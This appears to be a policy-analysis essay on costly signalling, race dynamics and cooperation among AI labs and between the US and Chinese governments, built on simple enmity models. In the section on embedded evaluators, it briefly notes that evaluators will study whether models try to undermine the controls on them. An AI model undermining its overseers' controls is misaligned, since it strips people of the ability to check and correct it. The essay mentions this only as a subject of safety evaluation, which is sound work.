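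### Comparing the cases

Four indicators help distinguish substantial cooperation from friendly announcements. They are what access a company gives a rival beyond what an ordinary customer gets, how often the companies cooperate, whether the cooperation leads to published results that a participant would rather hide, and whether it continues through a dispute.

| Case | Special access | Frequency | Unwelcome results published? | Survived a dispute? |
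|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's threat sharing | Jailbreaks and threat information | Since 2025, amount unknown | No | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in after their quarrels of early 2026 |
| 2025 cross-lab evaluation | Public models with some safeguards off | Once | Yes, about both companies | Yes |
| Proposed 2026 evaluation | Public models, other terms unclear | Apparently never | No | Abandoned, reason unknown |
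| Talks after the 2026 incidents | None reported | Several weeks by mid-September | No | Too early to tell |
| Work against copying | Detection methods | Reported in April 2026, amount unknown | No | Unknown |

The indicators shouldn't simply be added up. The Forum's sharing could be more valuable than the 2025 evaluation if members exchange urgent warnings every week, but it can't score well on publication because it is confidential by design. A company can also raise its score with little effort, for example by splitting one warning into ten.

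A more useful figure would be the delay between a company fixing a jailbreak in its own model and warning rivals whose models have the same weakness. A company that wanted its rivals to suffer would fix its own model and leave them to discover the weakness when someone exploited it. The Forum could publish the typical delay each year without naming any company or describing any jailbreak. If the delay grew after a public quarrel or just before a big product launch, that would be stronger evidence of how the companies regard each other than the existence of the agreement.

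## Which acts of cooperation are costly enough to be evidence of good intentions?

Warning a rival about a jailbreak takes little time or money, so a company might do it whatever it thinks of the rival. An act is good evidence of good intentions only if actors with bad intentions would be much less likely to do it. Economists and political scientists call such acts costly signals.

### Why expense isn't enough

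The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, so they pay every graduate a bonus worth 4. If the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 2 for able students and 6 for others, only the able students will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) notes that Spence assumed education had no effect on productivity. If the effort were equivalent to losing 2 for everyone, everyone would get a degree, and employers would learn nothing from it.

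In a race model, hostile competitors lose more than friendly ones when they give up part of their chance of winning. If a company transfers a probability x of winning to a rival, and both would build a safe system, its expected payoff falls by x × e, where e is its enmity. Giving up 20 percentage points would lower its payoff by 0.02 at e = 0.1 and by 0.18 at e = 0.9. Donating $100 million to safety research would cost a friendly company and a hostile one the same amount, so it would reveal little about how either felt about its rivals.

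*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) brought the idea to relations between states and distinguished two kinds of signal. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for dropping. Or they can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American threats of war believable.

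Willingness to cooperate is harder to show than willingness to fight. A state that will defend an ally loses nothing by vowing to do so, whereas a state that disarms becomes weaker even if its intentions are peaceful. A trustworthy company might likewise decline to send a costly signal because it can't risk falling behind.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek points out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in two ways. With tied hands, the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. With sunk costs, it pays at once, whatever it does next. Combining these differences in the other two ways gives instalment costs and reducible costs. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which is where the examples in this table come from:

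| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running tools that account for how a data centre uses its AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings are easier to inspect, which makes later checks cheaper |

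CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. This definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. A company that builds a testing facility has spent the money even if it then ignores the results. With instalment costs, the sender may stop paying, so a five-year safety budget is only a promise until the company spends it.

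Quek also tested how convincing each kind of cost is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The cost of the signal was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". With tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than one with no cost. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 did.

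This is odd, because Country X's final payoffs were the same with reducible costs as with tied hands. With a cost of 2, it lost nothing if it carried out the threat and lost 2 if it didn't. People may have doubted that X would ever face a future penalty. If so, a company could make a promise more convincing by paying a deposit that it gets back when it keeps its word. But each version had only about 140 readers, so the difference may be partly chance. People may also judge promises of restraint differently from threats of war.

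### How much should an act change a rival's mind?

In a hypothetical group of 100 trustworthy companies and 100 untrustworthy ones, the chance that any given company is trustworthy is 0.5. If 80 of the trustworthy companies and 60 of the untrustworthy ones make a safety pledge, pledging raises a company's chance of being trustworthy to 80/140, or 0.57. If 60 trustworthy companies and only 10 untrustworthy ones do something that requires a greater sacrifice, that act raises the chance to 60/70, or 0.86.

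Refusing to make the easy pledge is more informative than making it. Of the 60 companies that don't pledge, only 20 are trustworthy, so a refusal lowers the chance that a company is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.33.

In the two-lab example from the first section, a lab is careful only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will be. Suppose that trustworthy labs are careful and untrustworthy ones rush, and that a lab starts out 33% sure that its rival is trustworthy. A pledge from the rival would raise this to 40%, which isn't enough, while the costly act would raise it to 75%. Two pledges would raise it to 47% if they were independent evidence, but they usually aren't, because a lab willing to make one empty pledge will probably make another.

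These percentages are invented. Researchers could estimate real ones by collecting old pledges and checking how often companies that later cut corners had made them.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

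This is almost a promise to behave as if e were near 0. It applies only to safe rivals, so it leaves out most of the distrust that usually makes enmity hard to measure. Keeping it would also be strong evidence of good intentions, because stepping aside is a much bigger loss when e is high. If OpenAI stepped aside with a 40% chance of winning, and the rival's system was sure to be as safe as its own, OpenAI would lose 0.04 at e = 0.1 but 0.36 at e = 0.9.

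In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Making this promise required much less sacrifice than keeping it would, since AGI seemed far away and the Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, and its leaders could easily conclude that none is. The Charter sets no penalty if OpenAI keeps competing. To make the promise properly binding, OpenAI could let an independent panel judge when the condition applied, and agree in advance to owe the rival a large amount of computing power if it kept competing. A court might object, though, because the promise is an agreement to stop competing.

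It isn't clear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles*, although he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman's document doesn't say that it replaces the Charter, which OpenAI still had on its website two months later, in June. The campaign group Not For Private Gain also appears to list the clause among the commitments that survived OpenAI's restructuring. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause to a rival.

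Companies do sometimes withdraw promises openly. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

### Letting evaluators in

When Amodei called for the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access that its employees have. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had acted on their promises by late November, but on different terms:

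| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff, agreed separately for each assessment |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

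Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and Anthropic's other evaluators below it. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

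OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

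Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

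The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes more of the terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. METR had proposed a broader survey, but will study failures in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

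Even so, the arrangement clearly improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report.

A company that lets evaluators in takes on instalment costs, such as staff time and the risk of leaks, and ties its hands, because throwing the evaluators out would look bad. Access is evidence of good intentions because a reckless company has more to lose from an honest report than a careful one does. Limits on access weaken that evidence, since a company can use them to steer evaluators away from what it wants to hide. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pilots, which limit access more and end automatically after a few weeks or months.

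Either arrangement is mainly evidence about safety, so it can reduce a rival's distrust but reveals little about enmity. A company with an enmity of 0.9 and excellent safeguards would still willingly let METR confirm how good they were.

### The letter and the accord

Endorsing an open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a signature by itself doesn't slow a company's research. It can still constrain the company a little if employees or journalists later ask why its conduct doesn't match the letter.

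The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
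3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of the board reviews the audits and makes the company fix any problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". With the president present, refusing to sign would have been awkward for any company. If 95% of trustworthy companies and 90% of untrustworthy ones would have signed, an observer who gave a company a 50% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to only about 51% after it signs.

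Carrying out the accord would be more informative than signing it, but the companies had barely begun by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. ITPro reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so an observer who credited OpenAI both for the assessments and for carrying out the accord would be counting one act twice.

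The accord might have legal consequences later, but signing it still might not distinguish trustworthy companies from the rest. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that ignored the accord might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. But if the same standard applies to everyone, signing adds little to a company's legal risk.

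### What would count for states?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September would require each government to commit some technical staff and accept an occasional embarrassment. CSET notes that the United States benefited from the hotline it set up with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a hotline can be useful even to governments that don't trust each other at all. Agreeing to a channel is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, while admitting a serious accident through it would be stronger evidence because the government would have more to lose.

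A verifiable limit would require far greater sacrifices. If both countries capped the computing power that a developer could use to train one model, and let foreign inspectors check, each would give up some commercial gains and some secrecy, and would have to keep paying for inspections. A government that planned to cheat would also risk exposure.

The sacrifice wouldn't be equal, though. If the United States is ahead, a cap would make it harder for the United States to extend its lead, while China might gain time to catch up. Even a hostile Chinese government might welcome that, so China's agreement would be weaker evidence of goodwill than America's. A cap that took effect only once the two countries were level would be a fairer test.

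### Does a costly act prove good intentions?

A costly act may still serve the interests of whoever performs it. Suppose the US government awarded contracts only to companies with embedded evaluators, and this led 90% of trustworthy companies and 70% of untrustworthy ones to let them in. An observer who thought a company 50% likely to be trustworthy should then raise that estimate to only 56% after seeing it let evaluators in. But a profitable act can still be informative if an untrustworthy company would profit much less from it. For example, evaluators may help a careful company win customers but damage a reckless company's reputation.

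Rivals can also miss or misread a signal. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents who saw this signal were just as likely to back down as those who didn't. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but Altman still hurried to release ChatGPT. In Lin and Ralston's experiment, China's debt relief seemed to reassure think-tank researchers but not policymakers.

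CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments. A government may also send conflicting signals, as the United States did when it announced new chip restrictions days before the November summit. A private explanation can reduce the confusion, but only if the other side already has some reason to believe it.

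Cheap talk can be enough when the speakers' interests overlap. In the two-lab example, where e = 0.2, if one lab promises to be careful and its rival believes it, the rival will be careful too. The first lab then does better by keeping its promise (0.90) than by breaking it (0.80). The promise isn't completely reliable, because a lab that had already decided to rush would also gain from having a careful rival (0.80 instead of 0.72). This gain from lying is 0.4 × e, so it shrinks as enmity falls. When Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, they may have made it slightly easier for each company to expect caution from the others.

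Finally, a company may make a commitment to satisfy regulators rather than to reassure its rivals. OpenAI announced its assessments shortly after California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro. Anthropic might reasonably conclude that OpenAI was trying to satisfy officials, and learn nothing about how OpenAI would treat a competitor. Anthropic could still benefit if regulators would punish OpenAI for breaking the commitment, because it could then expect OpenAI to be careful without believing that OpenAI meant well.

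## Is rivalry between states more hostile than rivalry between firms?

OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same courts and regulators, which can punish some broken promises. The United States and China have no authority above them to do this, a situation political scientists call anarchy. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued about how much anarchy makes states care about relative gains, which are gains measured against a rival's. A strong concern for relative gains would make enmity, e, higher between states than between firms.

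### Why would a state mind a rival's gain?

Liberal theorists argued that institutions could help states cooperate even under anarchy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that these theorists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. The Open University quotes his later remark that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" because they want to survive. It also quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that even large gains for both sides wouldn't lead two states to cooperate while each feared how the other would use its new strength.

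According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of anonymous study notes, Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the difference. In the notes, k is lower between long-term allies with a common enemy, and higher if a state is in decline or if its partner could easily turn the gains into military power.

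This formula shows how a concern for relative gains would raise e. Suppose safe AI is worth 1 to the country that builds it and 0.8 to the loser, which still gets new medicines and cheaper goods. A disaster leaves both with 0. If k = 0, then e = 0.2. If k = 1, winning is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and losing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Losing is then half as good as winning, so e = 0.5. At k = 4, e reaches 1, even though the loser still gets the same medicines and goods.

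Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains his argument by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or has a hundred competitors, and that its behavior changes only with its situation. Similarly, a state that cares only about its own welfare may refuse a deal because its rival could use the gains to attack it. According to E-International Relations, cooperation becomes feasible when fighting would be harmful enough to prevent a war.

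Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so by this argument neither should worry much about the other's gains from ordinary AI. But a government that thought superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons would no longer have that reassurance. It could therefore have a low e for AI that recommends videos and an e close to 1 for superintelligence.

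The number of competitors matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but much less when there are more. Suppose a deal gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 3, and A has k = 3. If A and B are the only competitors, A's utility is 2 − 3 × (3 − 2) = −1, so it refuses. If there is a third competitor, C, which gets nothing, A's rivals gain 1.5 on average. If A compares itself with that average, its utility is 2 − 3 × (1.5 − 2) = 3.5, so it accepts, because it moves further ahead of C than it falls behind B.

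By this reasoning, deals that leave somebody out are hardest for two superpowers and should be easier for half a dozen developers. But if every developer has to slow down, having more developers makes things worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually means less safety, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

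In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal responded with another proof that didn't rely on those assumptions.

States can also end up in a costly rivalry without suspecting each other of wanting more territory. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), a state that arms to deter an attack gains less from peace because it has to keep paying for the arms. This makes attacking more tempting, so its rival has to arm more too.

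### What can firms do that states can't?

A company that loses a race can license the winner's model or merge with the winner. Its staff can get jobs there, and some of its investors may already own shares in both companies. An investor with 5% of each wouldn't mind which one succeeded if the total profit was the same. Bova and colleagues suggest that a firm might also prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because going first may not be a big advantage, and because a disaster might damage the wider economy that the firm depends on. Above all, the police and the army still protect a company that has lost its market.

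On the other hand, companies go out of business far more often than countries disappear, so losing a technological race is more likely to destroy a firm than a state. A founder who has spent ten years on a start-up may see its collapse as a personal catastrophe, and may also hold a grudge, as Musk seems to against OpenAI.

States also have more practice at managing rivalry. Brundage and Werner (2025) point out in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance while signing arms control agreements and setting up hotlines. The two countries also ran the Joint Verification Experiment to work out how to check compliance with nuclear treaties. The leading AI companies have cooperated through the Frontier Model Forum only since 2023.

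The law even makes it easier for states than for firms to agree to slow AI development. American courts will enforce a licence between two developers, but might strike down an agreement to slow development. Two governments can lawfully make such an agreement, although no court can enforce it. They would have to rely on retaliation, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage.

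### Comparing three rivalries

The table compares three relationships: between two American developers, between an American developer and a Chinese one, and between the two governments. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its main models.

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic and DeepSeek | US and Chinese governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | Leaders insult each other but agree that the industry should slow down | Anthropic objects mainly to the government that DeepSeek answers to | Both want AI under human control, and Trump wants to keep the American lead |
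| Contact | Safety talks in 2026 | No direct talks reported | Summits and a formal dialogue |
| Sharing | Jailbreaks, threat information and one round of tests | DeepSeek publishes its models, but Anthropic keeps its own private | An incident channel, agreed in principle |
| Enforcement | Courts and contracts | Terms of service, which are hard to enforce abroad | Retaliation |
| Recent hostile acts | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's general access to Claude | Anthropic bans Chinese-owned customers and accuses DeepSeek of copying Claude | Chip restrictions, and a Chinese threat of countermeasures |

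The governments have done the most harm, since an export rule can affect a whole country's industry, while losing access to Claude inconvenienced some of OpenAI's engineers. But the governments also meet more often and more formally than the American and Chinese developers do. If we judged hostility by lack of cooperation instead of harm, Anthropic and DeepSeek would look like the most hostile of the three pairs.

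The lack of contact between Anthropic and DeepSeek would be a misleading measure of hostility, because the two companies have less freedom to cooperate. Anthropic has to obey American export law, and DeepSeek has to obey the Chinese government. Their lack of contact may reflect their governments' positions more than their own.

### What do the developers say about each other's countries?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written more about this than most heads of AI companies. In The Wall Street Journal in January 2025, he called for strong export controls and said Trump had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world (Amodei, 2025). He expected that by 2027 AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields and able to do jobs such as designing new weapons.

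Later that month, DeepSeek released R1, a model that outperformed several leading American ones and needed far less computing power. Amodei responded with an essay, and Schneider, who interviewed him for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes his claim that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". But Amodei also wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek itself as an adversary, and objected instead to the authoritarian government it answered to.

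Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for using it. It says democracies mainly need to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate that China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, and that its labs were using distillation (Chhabra (2025)).

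These are fears about what Beijing would do with AI that worked perfectly, so they raise e directly. Anthropic could have a high e towards DeepSeek even if Amodei liked and respected everyone there.

American developers also restrict Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by businesses based in China or other countries where it doesn't sell, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data with the government. Anthropic later said that cutting off firms linked to the Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

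A sacrifice of that size suggests the fear is sincere, though the rule also makes it harder for competitors to copy Claude. The rule reflects distrust of the Chinese government rather than a judgement about each customer, since it would exclude a careful Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore but not a careless American bank.

Chinese developers have been less openly hostile. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China couldn't follow others forever and should produce original research. He said access to advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money. He thought keeping models closed gave a company only a temporary advantage, and described open release as more cultural than commercial.

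Liang's remarks sound more like ambition than enmity. Publishing a model also helps rivals, who can study and use it for free, so it is some evidence of a low e. But free models make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs. One founder's remarks can't show what other Chinese developers think, or what DeepSeek would do if Beijing gave it orders.

### Would a bigger American lead make AI safer?

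Amodei wants American developers to slow down together and stay ahead of China. These aims are compatible if the lead is long enough. Companies a year ahead could spend up to a year on extra safety work before a Chinese rival caught up, but they could use that lead only once.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an essay by Amodei, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidal. Brundage and Werner make a narrower objection. They accept that the United States should compete, but think China will eventually build very powerful AI anyway. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might respond with extreme measures, from cutting corners on safety to declaring war.

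The race model can represent both sides of this argument, because with full information the leader's safety is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they may also increase China's enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.25 while China's enmity rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.33 to 0.31. Controls make the race safer in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase the enmity.

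### Does rivalry with China make American companies cooperate or hurry?

A common threat could make rivals both cooperate and compete more. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model enemies who join forces against such a threat. Because the allies also distrust each other, each commits more resources to the fight and leaves less of it to its partner. By analogy, American developers might share ways of detecting copying by Chinese developers while each spends more on its own models to beat both China and each other.

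Governments can also turn their own rivalry into pressure on companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that states raced by proxy through companies in most of its simulation games, and directly in a large minority. The government tended to focus on competing with China, while the labs focused on rapid development. The games show how people expect governments and labs to behave, and real ones may behave differently.

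National-security policy can also directly restrict American developers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, three days after launching Fable 5, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

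Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. But the order is poor evidence of hostility to China, since it applied equally to British and Japanese users. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have influenced the order.

Whatever the government's motive, such an order can intensify competition at home. A company that can't sell its best models may lose customers to American rivals, which gives it a reason to rush out a replacement. If similar orders became common, developers might also hire fewer foreign researchers, and so lose some of their friendships with people at companies abroad.

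Researchers could use the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips to test whether companies hurry because of China or because of each other. If the rule lengthens the American lead, companies that were hurrying because of China should start testing their models for longer, while those hurrying because of each other should carry on as before. Researchers could also compare how much testing times fall after a strong Chinese release and after an equally strong American one.

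Researchers would need to measure cooperation separately, for example by how quickly companies warn each other about jailbreaks. If warnings became faster while tests became shorter, rivalry with China might be leading companies both to cooperate more and to rush their testing.

An experiment could control the conditions better. Fernández Domingos and Han's race game had only two players, so it couldn't test how an outside threat changes their behaviour. In a three-player version, researchers could tell two Americans that the third player was either American or Chinese, and let the first two share warnings about setbacks. They could then see whether a Chinese opponent made the first two share more warnings, choose Unsafe more often, or both.

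### What if every pair has a different enmity?

Many race models use the same level of enmity, e, for every pair of competitors, so only the top two teams matter when everyone has full information. If e differs between pairs, the third-place team can determine how much care the leader takes.

Suppose an American company leads, another American company is second and a Chinese company is third. Either follower would overtake the leader if the leader's safety were higher than the gap between the leader and that follower, divided by that follower's enmity.

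| Follower | Gap behind the leader | Enmity towards the leader | Highest safety before it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Chinese company | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The Chinese company forces the leader to keep its safety down to 0.25, even though the American company is closer to the leader. A model that gave both followers the average enmity of 0.55 would predict a safety of 0.18, based only on the American company.

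Using a single value of e could also lead to the wrong policy. Reducing enmity between the American companies from 0.3 to 0.1 would leave the leader's safety at 0.25, while reducing the Chinese company's enmity from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise it to 0.33.

The result also depends on who makes the Chinese company's decisions. Suppose Beijing's enmity is 0.8 and the company founder's is only 0.3. If the founder decides how much care to take, the company would not overtake until the leader's safety passed 0.67, so the American follower would set the limit at 0.33. If Beijing decides, the limit is 0.25. A modeller therefore needs to know how much control a government has over its developers, as well as how much each of them minds losing.
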